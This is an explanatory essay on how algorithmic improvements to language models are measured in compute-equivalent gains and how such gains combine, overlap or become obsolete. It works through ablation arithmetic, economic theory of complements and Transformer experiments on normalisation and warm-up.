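# How algorithmic improvements to language models combine, overlap and replace one another, and what this means for models of AI progress

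## How algorithmic progress is measured in units of compute

Algorithmic progress in language models is the reduction over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built from such models. Models get better partly because developers use more computation and partly because researchers find better ways to use it. Forecasters tend to combine these better methods into one number by treating each improvement as an independent factor and multiplying the factors together. Experiments have cast doubt on this approach. Some improvements overlap, some depend on others, some become useless when a new design arrives, and some help developers with a lot of computation much more than those with little.

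### Loss, compute and the curve that joins them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss: the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10% every time would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6. (Older papers often report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.)

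Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that nearly everyone now uses. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

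C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest runs have since probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

More compute buys a lower loss, and it does so with surprising regularity. Chinchilla's developers, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with the formula

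L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The middle term is the penalty for having a finite model and the last term the penalty for training it on finite data. E is the irreducible loss. It remains however large the model and the dataset become, because text is never wholly predictable. If the developer divides every compute budget between parameters and tokens in the best way, both penalties shrink at the same rate and the formula reduces to one variable:

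L(C) = E + K·C^(−a)

This is a scaling law, and *a* is its scaling exponent. The part of the loss above the floor, L − E, is called the reducible loss. It forms a straight line with slope −*a* when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes.

The exponents are small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) fitted a value of 0.093 to a series of small modern models. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 6%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. This is why people measure algorithmic progress in compute. A new method that lowers the reducible loss by 6% looks trivial on the loss scale, but it gives the same improvement as doubling the compute.

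*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Many published figures for algorithmic progress rely on this kind of extrapolation, because nobody is going to use 10^24 FLOP to train an obsolete model just to measure its performance.

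### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new method needs 10^20. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over the old one, which is called the reference algorithm.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" to compare, in a common unit, techniques that raise scores on different benchmarks. The researcher trains a model with compute C, adds the improvement and records the performance, then estimates the compute C′ that the same family of models would need to match that performance without the improvement. The gain is C′/C. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had already applied the same idea to image classifiers, and found that by 2019 a developer could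 match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 44 times less compute.

A gain is always relative to a reference algorithm, a measure and a level of performance, and changing any of these can change the gain substantially. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gives a gain of about a factor of 5 on general science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. The gain also depends on how the reference algorithm was tuned. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30 instead of 44 if its developers had stopped there.

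Gundlach and colleagues generalise the gain from a single number to a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. On a plot of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, each method is a falling line, and the horizontal distance between the lines at a given loss shows the gain. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every level of compute and a single number describes it fully. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

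The algebra is short. Let the old method have constants K₁ and a₁, and the new one K₂ and a₂, with the same irreducible loss (a reasonable assumption, since the floor belongs to the text and not to the model). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain yields

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

When a₁ = a₂, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. Otherwise the gain changes with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, two types of network described below. With these exponents, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. They report a gain of 7.9 where the reducible loss is 3.4, and of 29 where it is 2.5. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tests for scale dependence more simply, by comparing the new method with its predecessor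 at a baseline level of compute and again at a higher one.

The gain function takes the old method's compute, C, as its input, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's compute. This makes no difference if the gain is constant, but it does for the LSTM and the Transformer. The same two lines give a gain that grows 1.9-fold per tenfold increase in LSTM compute and 2.4-fold per tenfold increase in Transformer compute. If the old method stops improving at some loss, the gain is undefined below that loss, because no amount of compute would get the old method any lower.

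Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the algorithms in use. A run of 10^24 FLOP with algorithms five times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because the reference algorithms would need that much compute to perform as well. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of how much effective compute grew in the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in raw compute by a 25-fold increase in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, and called this the speculative part of their paper. Such calculations have since become routine. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year.

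### What counts as an improvement

The largest changes are to the architecture, the overall design of the network. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps and drops. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention to let each position draw directly on all the earlier tokens in its context. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but worse on later ones. A more recent variant of the Transformer, the mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters on each token.

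Researchers swap components within an architecture, such as the activation function, which is the nonlinear step inside each layer; normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep training stable; and the position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its errors. Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) come up most often.

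Some improvements change only how a developer allocates compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same compute budget.

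Better training data, such as filtered text or text written by another model, also reduces the amount of compute needed. A post in Gradient Updates, an opinion newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, therefore calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer and "software progress" a better term. Post-training covers what developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct answers. It has become very important to what models can do, but it is harder to measure in units of compute because it improves performance on particular tasks much more than it improves the loss.

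### The assumption that gains multiply

Suppose one improvement has a gain of 2 and another has a gain of 3. Analysts usually assume that a developer who adopts both gets a gain of 6. Under this assumption, the logarithms of the gains add, so an analyst can sum the contributions of many improvements and calculate each one's share of the total.

Suppose the reference algorithm needs 600 units of compute to reach some loss. Adding improvement A reduces this to 300, a gain of 2, and adding B on top of A reduces it to 100, a further gain of 3. The joint gain is 600/100 = 6. Successive gains must multiply in this way if each is measured against the system just before it and all are measured at the same loss, because the intermediate figures cancel. In practice, someone has usually measured B by itself, finding that it takes the reference algorithm from 600 units to 200, and the analyst assumes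 that B will still divide the compute by 3 when A is already in place. But B might only halve the 300 units needed with A, which would leave the developer at 150 units and make the joint gain 4.

The assumption is appealing because it lets one number stand for all algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its models of AI progress around a single quantity for algorithmic efficiency. As a simple illustration, it gives a 700-fold rise between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, based on the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It adds that a fuller accounting would allow for scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates its own trend to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023.

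Regulators can also use such a number, because a rule that applies to training runs above a fixed amount of compute becomes less effective as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep pace over two years, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 9 on the low estimate and 3,600 on the high one.

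Researchers doubted early on that efficiency gains could simply be multiplied together. Hernandez and Brown warned that such gains may combine "in a hard to predict, non-linear manner". In their data, GoogLeNet, an image classifier with a sparser design than AlexNet's, had a 4.3-fold gain. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling values inside the network, had a reported 14-fold gain. Multiplying the two gives 60, yet ShuffleNet, which has a sparse design, batch normalisation and further improvements, had only a 25-fold gain. The comparison is rough, since the figure of 14 refers to a higher target accuracy, but the shortfall is large. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from ShuffleNet to measure its contribution, the network did not learn at all. Improvements interact in this way when the effect of one depends on what else is in the system. Gundlach and colleagues have since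 found similar shortfalls in language models.

Replacement causes a different kind of error, because improvements specific to an old architecture are lost when developers switch to a new one. For example, developers of LSTMs learned to set the bias of the forget gate, which controls how much of the old state to keep, so that the network retained information early in training. Transformers have no forget gate, so this improvement doesn't carry over to them, and a running product of efficiency gains that still includes it overstates progress.

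The gain from an improvement can also vary with scale, even if no improvement affects another. When two loss curves are not parallel, there is no single factor to put into the product. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an imaginary method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. A laboratory that measured it only on small models would record a modest improvement and might well decide not to use it.

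## How to tell complements, substitutes and obsolete improvements apart

A researcher can find out how two improvements, A and B, interact by measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss with the old system, with only A added, with only B added, and with both added. Suppose the old system needs 120 units, adding only A cuts this to 60, and adding only B cuts it to 40. A alone then reduces compute by a factor of 2, and B alone by a factor of 3. The compute needed with both has to be measured too, because it can't be calculated from the other three figures.

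If A and B are independent, their gains multiply to 6 and the system with both needs 20 units. The interaction factor is the joint gain divided by the product of the separate gains, so here it is 6/6 = 1.

Now suppose the system with both needs 30 units. The joint gain is 4 and the interaction factor is 4/6, or 0.67, so A and B are substitutes. This could happen if both made training more stable and either one alone provided most of the stability needed. If the system with both needs just 12 units, the joint gain is 10 and the interaction factor is 1.67, so A and B are complements. For example, A might allow training at a high learning rate (the size of the adjustments the optimizer makes), and B might be a design that learns best at high rates.

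If the system with both improvements needs 40 units, the same as the system with B alone, B has made A obsolete. The joint gain is then 3 and the interaction factor is 0.5. Obsolescence is an extreme case of substitution in which only one of the improvements still helps when added to the other. Adding B to a system with A reduces the requirement from 60 units to 40, a gain of 1.5, but adding A to a system with B gains nothing. If the system with both needed 50 units, A would be harmful once B was in place. Sometimes, as with the forget-gate bias and the Transformer, nobody can build a system with both, so the pair has no interaction factor.

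The comparison across the four cells has to use a loss that even the weakest system can reach. In their experiments on Transformer components, Gundlach and colleagues used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model achieved, and retuned the learning rate for each alteration. Without retuning, a researcher can mistake the effect of bad settings for an interaction. For example, Gundlach and colleagues point to work that found only a very small gap between SGD and Adam for training Transformers with the right settings, although researchers had long thought SGD was inherently worse. Comparing a badly tuned SGD Transformer with three well-tuned systems would make Adam and the Transformer look more complementary than they are.

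The interaction factor is noisier than a single gain because it depends on four measurements instead of two. If each compute figure has an independent error of 10%, a gain has an error of about 14% and the interaction factor an error of about 20%. A measured factor of 0.9 or 1.1 would then be consistent with the improvements acting independently.

### Add-one and leave-one-out tests

Researchers seldom build all four systems. In an add-one test, they add one improvement to the old system and measure the gain. In a leave-one-out test, they revert one improvement in the modern system and measure how much more compute it then needs. Most ablation studies, which measure what each part of a system contributes, are leave-one-out tests.

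The two tests give different answers whenever improvements interact. Write C₀ for the compute that the old system needs, C_A and C_B for the systems with one improvement, and C_AB for the system with both. The add-one gains, the joint gain and the interaction factor are

g_A = C₀/C_A,  g_B = C₀/C_B,  G = C₀/C_AB,  I = G/(g_A·g_B)

Reverting A in the modern system leaves a system with only B, so the leave-one-out gain of A is C_B/C_AB. Call this h_A. It equals G/g_B, which is the same as g_A·I. By the same reasoning h_B = g_B·I. Multiplying the two gives

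h_A·h_B = g_A·g_B·I² = G·I

whereas the product of the add-one gains is G/I.

Each leave-one-out gain includes the whole interaction, so multiplying the two gains counts the interaction twice. Multiplying the add-one gains leaves it out. For complements, reverting A takes the system from 12 units to 40, a factor of 3.33, and reverting B takes it from 12 to 60, a factor of 5. The product is 16.7, but the true joint gain is 10. For substitutes, the leave-one-out gains are 40/30 = 1.33 and 60/30 = 2, and their product of 2.67 is less than the true joint gain of 4.

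| Relation | Compute with both | Joint gain | Interaction factor | Product of add-one gains | Product of leave-one-out gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Substitutes | 30 | 4 | 0.67 | 6 | 2.67 |
| B makes A obsolete | 40 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Complements | 12 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 16.7 |

Improvements are substitutes if their joint gain is smaller than the product of their add-one gains, but complements if it is smaller than the product of their leave-one-out gains. The second case is easy to misread, because a shortfall sounds like overlap. Gundlach and colleagues describe their Transformer improvements as "sub-multiplicative", but they multiplied leave-one-out gains, so their result implies that the components are complements on balance.

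Their own explanation fits this reading. They imagine putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the parts around it. Someone who did the same with each of the other parts and multiplied the losses would conclude that cars had improved much more than they have.

In the extreme case, a system stops working when a researcher removes one component, as ShuffleNet did without batch normalisation. The leave-one-out gain is then infinite or undefined, and we can conclude only that the rest of the system needs that component.

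### Why the order of adoption matters

Successive gains always multiply to the joint gain, but the size of each one depends on which improvement the developer adopts first. In the example with complements, adopting A first takes the system from 120 units to 60, and adding B takes it to 12, so A appears to give a factor of 2 and B a factor of 5. If the developer adopts B first, the system goes from 120 to 40 and then to 12, so B appears to give a factor of 3 and A a factor of 3.33. On a logarithmic scale, A's share of the total gain is 30% when it comes first and 52% when it comes second, although the final system is the same.

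When two improvements interact, the effect of the interaction is counted in the measured gain of whichever arrives second, raising it if they are complements and lowering it if they are substitutes. In the substitutes example, A appears to give a factor of 2 if it comes first and only 1.33 if it comes second. Where B makes A obsolete, A gives a factor of 2 if it comes first and no gain if it comes second. Both figures are correct, because A halved the compute needed before B existed and no longer reduces it now. But it is a mistake to multiply A's original factor of 2 by B's factor of 3 over the old system, which gives 6 when the joint gain is 3.

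An interaction between two improvements is a property of the pair, so we can't determine by measurement how to divide their joint gain between them. One convention, the Shapley value, credits each improvement with the gain from adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the improvements.

### More than two improvements

With three or more improvements, the joint gain is the product of all the separate gains, the interaction factors for all the pairs, and a further factor for each larger group. The factor for a group of three is whatever remains after allowing for the separate gains and the three pairs, and so on upwards. Each leave-one-out gain contains every interaction that involves the improvement in question. The product of the leave-one-out gains therefore counts an interaction between two improvements twice, an interaction among three improvements three times, and so on.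 The true joint gain contains each of them once. On a logarithmic scale, the excess is

log(h₁·h₂·…·hₙ) − log G = Σ (|T| − 1)·log I_T

where the sum runs over every group T of two or more improvements, |T| is the number of improvements in the group, and I_T is the group's interaction factor. Pairs have a weight of 1, threes a weight of 2 and fours a weight of 3.

Since this is a sum, positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose A, B and C each give a factor of 2 alone. A and B are complements with an interaction factor of 3, A and C are substitutes with a factor of 0.5, B and C are independent, and there is no three-way interaction. The joint gain is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 12. The leave-one-out gains are 3 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, and their product is 18. A researcher who saw only that 18 exceeds 12 would rightly conclude that complements dominate, but could not tell that A and C are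 substitutes. A researcher who saw C's leave-one-out gain of 1 might dismiss C, although adding it alone to the old system would halve the compute needed.

Testing every interaction among n improvements requires 2^n systems, because each improvement can be present or absent. That means 16 systems for four improvements, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each system may also need several training runs, since the best learning rate may differ between systems. Researchers choose leave-one-out studies because they need far fewer systems. A study of ten improvements needs only 11, or 12 if it includes the old system to measure the joint gain.

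Running both kinds of test on ten improvements takes 22 systems and can reveal interactions among three or more improvements. If only pairs interact, the joint gain equals the geometric mean of the add-one product and the leave-one-out product. In the two-improvement example with complements, that is the square root of 6 × 16.7, or 10. If the geometric mean differs from the measured joint gain by more than the noise, some interactions must involve three or more improvements. A match is weaker evidence that only pairs interact, since larger interactions might cancel out.

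A fractional factorial design is a more systematic way to reduce the number of runs. It tests a subset of the possible systems, balanced so that each improvement is present in half of them. With five improvements, 16 of the 32 systems are enough to estimate the five individual effects and the ten pairwise interactions, provided that larger interactions are negligible. With ten improvements, a standard design can do the same with 128 systems instead of 1,024. Every estimate also uses the results from every system, which averages out some of the noise.

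Testing only some combinations of improvements makes some effects impossible to separate. Suppose a researcher has three improvements and builds only four systems: one with A, one with B, one with C and one with all three. The estimate of A's effect then includes the interaction between B and C. If the estimate is large, A may be valuable, or B and C may work well together, and the researcher can't tell which from those four systems alone. A smaller design is therefore a good way to save compute only to the extent that the researcher can safely assume some interactions are negligible.

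### Complements in economics

The economist Francis Edgeworth gave a similar definition of complements in an 1897 paper on monopoly, and Vilfredo Pareto later gave the same one. In Hicks and Allen's restatement (*A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, 1934), two goods are complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. A good's marginal utility is the extra satisfaction that a little more of it would bring.

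Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, apply Edgeworth's idea to how companies organise themselves. They wanted to explain why firms outside Japan had often failed when they copied single features of Japanese business practice, while some that copied many at once had succeeded. They define activities as complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others.

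They state this as an inequality. For two activities that a firm either adopts or does not, with a payoff *f*, it becomes

f(A) − f(neither) ≤ f(both) − f(B)

so adding A must be worth at least as much when B is present as when it is absent. Mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. Payoffs add in this inequality, whereas compute-equivalent gains multiply, so the natural payoff for a language model is the logarithm of the gain over the old system. The inequality then becomes log g_A ≤ log G − log g_B, which is the same as an interaction factor of at least 1. (Milgrom and Roberts count the borderline case, a factor of exactly 1, as complementary. Here it counts as independent.)

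Milgrom and Roberts trace the theory to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s. They had already used it in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) to model the shift from mass production to flexible factories, partly because it does not require smooth or convex functions. It therefore also suits algorithms, since a developer cannot adopt part of a new position encoding.

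Milgrom and Roberts show that more than two activities can be established as complements by checking each pair while holding the others fixed, provided the check succeeds at every setting of the others. Testing each pair once against the same background isn't enough, because two improvements may be complements in an old architecture and substitutes in a new one.

Complementary changes can also be harmful one at a time and beneficial together. Suppose adding A to the 120-unit system raises the requirement to 150 units, adding B raises it to 133, and adding both lowers it to 40. An add-one test would lead a laboratory to reject both changes, although together they cut the requirement by a factor of 3. Milgrom and Roberts use this to explain why piecemeal reforms of companies fail, and why managers may abandon a good plan halfway through when results get worse. A laboratory that accepts only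 changes that help by themselves could miss better combinations for the same reason.

They also show that complementary choices tend to rise and fall together when circumstances change. This makes interactions hard to measure from the historical record. If developers usually adopt A and B together, published models will mostly have both or neither, and studying more models of those two kinds will not show what each improvement does alone.

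### Why benchmark points do not add up like compute

Hicks and Allen thought that Edgeworth's definition had a fatal flaw. A person's choices reveal which combinations of goods they prefer, but not by how much. If some function φ ranks the combinations correctly, so does its square (for positive values) or any other increasing function of it, F(φ). The proof in Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, takes one line of calculus. Edgeworth's test depends on the sign of the cross-derivative, which measures how the marginal utility of one good changes with the quantity of the other. After the change of scale it is

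∂²F(φ)/∂x∂y = F′(φ)·φ_xy + F″(φ)·φ_x·φ_y

where the subscripts stand for derivatives. The first term keeps the sign of the original cross-derivative, since F′ is positive. The second can have either sign, depending on which way F curves. The same two goods can therefore be complementary on one scale and competitive on another, and Hicks and Allen rejected the definition for this reason.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to compute-equivalent gains, because compute has a natural unit. Doubling a training run's compute means the same thing whoever measures it, and developers have to pay for the extra compute. The objection does apply to benchmark scores. Suppose the odds that a model answers a question correctly rise in proportion to its effective compute, and that A and B independently multiply effective compute by 2 and 3. A model that starts at 10% reaches 18% with A, 25% with B and 40%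 with both. Adding the separate gains in percentage points would predict only 33%, so A and B look like complements. A model that starts at 80% reaches 89% with A, 92% with B and 96% with both. Adding the gains would predict an impossible 101%, so the same two improvements look like substitutes.

The reversal follows from the formula when φ is the logarithm of effective compute and F is the curve that turns it into a score. A and B are independent on the scale of φ, so the first term is zero and only the term with the curvature of F remains. A typical benchmark curve is S-shaped, so it bends upwards while scores are low and downwards as they approach 100%.

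Additive score gains therefore imply multiplicative compute gains only where the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If A and B had together taken the first model from 10% to 33%, their score gains would have added exactly, but a score of 33% corresponds to a joint compute gain of only 4.5 instead of 6. The mismatch is much smaller for small changes in loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, compute gains of 2 and 3 lower the reducible loss by 6.2% and 9.7%, and together they lower it by 15.3%, close to the sum of 15.9%.

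Even when gains are measured in compute, the definition depends on using ratios. In the original example, A saves 60 of the 120 units and B saves 80. Together they can't save 140, so measured by units saved, A and B would have to be substitutes. Ratios are the better choice here because forecasters multiply gains, and the interaction factor measures how far the actual combined gain is from that product.

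### Substitution between researchers and compute

The word "substitute" has another meaning in forecasts of AI progress. Economists who model AI research often need to know how easily a laboratory could replace human researchers with more compute for experiments, or the reverse, without changing the pace of discovery. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Hicks and Allen use in their theory of consumer choice. For two goods, it is the percentage change in their proportions divided by the percentage change in the rate at which one makes up for the loss of the other. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions.

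This elasticity concerns the inputs to research, whereas the interaction factor concerns the algorithms it produces. The two measures can also classify the same pair differently. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of their compute. A laboratory that lost half its researchers could maintain its pace by doubling its compute, so the two inputs are substitutes to some degree, with an elasticity of 1. But extra compute also increases how much each additional researcher adds to the pace, so the inputs are complements in Edgeworth's sense, and Milgrom and Roberts list functions of this type among their examples. On a logarithmic scale the inputs are independent, because doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 41% however much compute the laboratory has.

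## Transformer components that depend on one another

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from Transformer components multiply by reverting components of a modern Transformer to older versions, one at a time and then together. The model had only 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version of the model on C4, a collection of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Chinchilla's training used nearly 400 million times as much. For each version of the model, they tried three learning rates, or more if the usual one was not the best, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss typically gives the right next token a probability of about 0.5%.

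### Single gains and the joint gain

| Component | Older option | Newer option | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalisation | Post-norm | Pre-norm | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05 |

SwiGLU passes a layer's input through two sets of weights and uses one result to scale the other. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. The gain of 1.44 applies to passages of 128 tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues expect it to vary with length. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the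 subtraction. Post-norm and pre-norm networks differ in where they normalize, as explained below.

Gundlach and colleagues then reverted all of these settings at once, turning what they call the Modern Transformer into the Retro Transformer. The first four gains in the table multiply to 3.43, and a schedule gain of about 3% brings the product to the 3.55 they report. But the Modern Transformer's measured gain over the Retro Transformer was only 1.33.

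They found a similar shortfall when they compared the Modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. This adds almost no evidence to the earlier comparison, because both figures include the same gain of about 6 from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The predicted figure is that gain multiplied by 3.55 and the measured figure is that gain multiplied by 1.33, so the prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons.

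### How strong the dependence is

All the single gains come from leave-one-out tests, so the excess of their product over the joint gain suggests that the components are complements. However, the paper's appendix is unclear about the baseline. It describes the 3.6-million-parameter model as using GeLU, but also as identical to the Modern Transformer, which uses SwiGLU. If the baseline used GeLU, the gain of 1.17 for SwiGLU would still be correct, because the same two models are compared either way. The other gains would then come from a system without SwiGLU, so the excess would still indicate complements, but only among position encoding, normalisation and schedule.

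The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 1.33 from scaling laws fitted to runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, but the Modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15. The single gains come from runs at that loss. In a footnote, they use individual training curves instead and find a gain of 2.7 over the Retro Transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. The product of 3.55 is then too high by a factor of only 1.31, and the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer shrinks from about 6 to 2.2.

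We can check which joint gain is more plausible by calculating the product of the add-one gains that each implies. If components interact only in pairs, this product equals the square of the joint gain divided by the product of the leave-one-out gains. A joint gain of 1.33 implies an add-one product of 0.5, which would mean that the modern components, each tried alone in the Retro Transformer, make it worse on balance. A joint gain of 2.7 implies an add-one product of about 2.

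Experiments that add a single change to other Transformers support the higher figure. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested changes individually on a Transformer with 223 million parameters in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* SwiGLU alone lowered the model's final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm alone lowered it to 1.821. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, rotary encoding alone gave a gain of 1.87 in a model with about 50 million parameters and 1.35 in one with about 110 million.

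The same experiments tested rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention together. FlashAttention computes attention faster on the chip but saves hardly any arithmetic. In the smaller model, the joint gain was 3.48 and the product of the add-one gains was 3.65, which gives an interaction factor of about 0.95. In the larger model, the gains were 1.80 and 1.92, which gives a factor of about 0.94. Both factors are close enough to 1 that the components may well be independent. This is some evidence against a strong dependence between rotary encoding and normalisation in general, although it does not bear on where the normalisation goes.

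Measurement error could also explain much of the excess that Gundlach and colleagues found. The Modern Transformer's compute figure enters all five single gains but the joint gain only once, so any error in it has four times the effect on the comparison. If every compute figure had an independent error of 10%, the excess would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. An excess of 1.31 would be well within that range, and one of 2.67 roughly two standard errors from no interaction. They tried learning rates 1.8 times apart, so an altered model whose best rate fell between two of them would look worse than it should, which would inflate the product of the single gains.

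Gundlach and colleagues tested post-norm with RMSNorm and pre-norm with LayerNorm in an otherwise modern model, but not post-norm with LayerNorm, the combination the Retro Transformer uses. The prediction for that combination multiplies the two measured factors, 1.87 and 1.09, to get 2.04. If reverting both settings together lowered efficiency by a factor of 1.55, that would explain the whole excess on the training-curve figures, and the other components could be independent.

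Differences in random starting values can create an apparent interaction. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing position-related terms from attention changed the benefit of a particular treatment of the training data. The versions with and without these terms used the same random seed, but the program generated their random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 sets of parameters they shared began with different values. Copying the starting values from one version to the other changed the estimated interaction from −0.69 to +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

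The components in the Modern Transformer are therefore probably complements on balance, but the evidence is weak, and the true excess could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of nearly 3. Experiments on particular pairs give better evidence that components can depend on one another, and show why.

### Normalisation and learning-rate warm-up

Each layer of a Transformer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, and the network adds the output of each step to its input. If *F* is the step and *x* the vector passing through the network, the two placements of normalisation are

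post-norm: x ← Norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

The original Transformer used post-norm. To train it, developers needed a warm-up, a period at the start in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero to its peak. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, explained why. They analysed the gradients, which tell the optimizer how to adjust each parameter, at the moment before training begins. For a network with width *d* and *L* layers, the gradient in the last feed-forward step is at most of the order

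post-norm: d·√(ln d)

pre-norm: d·√(ln d / L)

A normalisation step shrinks the gradients that pass back through it, and shrinks them more when its input is larger. With pre-norm, the vector passed between layers grows as each layer adds to it, so the final normalisation divides the gradients by about √L, where L is the number of layers. With post-norm, the network rescales the vector after every step, so the gradients near the output stay large however many layers there are. A high learning rate at the start of training then makes huge changes to the layers near the output.

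The value of a longer warm-up depended on both where normalization was placed and the peak learning rate. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm Transformer trained with Adam scored 8.45 BLEU (a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one) without warm-up and about 34 with a warm-up of 4,000 steps. A pre-norm Transformer reached about 34 with no warm-up. With a warm-up of only 500 steps, the post-norm model scored 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

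Warm-up complements post-norm, which hardly works without it, but substitutes for pre-norm, since either one stabilises training. In general, if we swap which version of one component counts as old and which as new, the interaction factor turns into its reciprocal, so 0.5 becomes 2. We therefore have to specify what each component replaces when we call two of them complements.

Xiong and colleagues also give an add-one estimate for pre-norm. At the same peak learning rate, their pre-norm model did as well after 9 passes through the data as the post-norm model did after 15, a factor of 1.67. Gundlach and colleagues got a factor of 1.87 when they replaced pre-norm with post-norm in a modern system. The tasks differ, but the similar figures suggest that the benefit of pre-norm depends little on the other modern components, provided that warm-up is present. Both the Modern and the Retro Transformer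 used warm-up for the first 10% of training.

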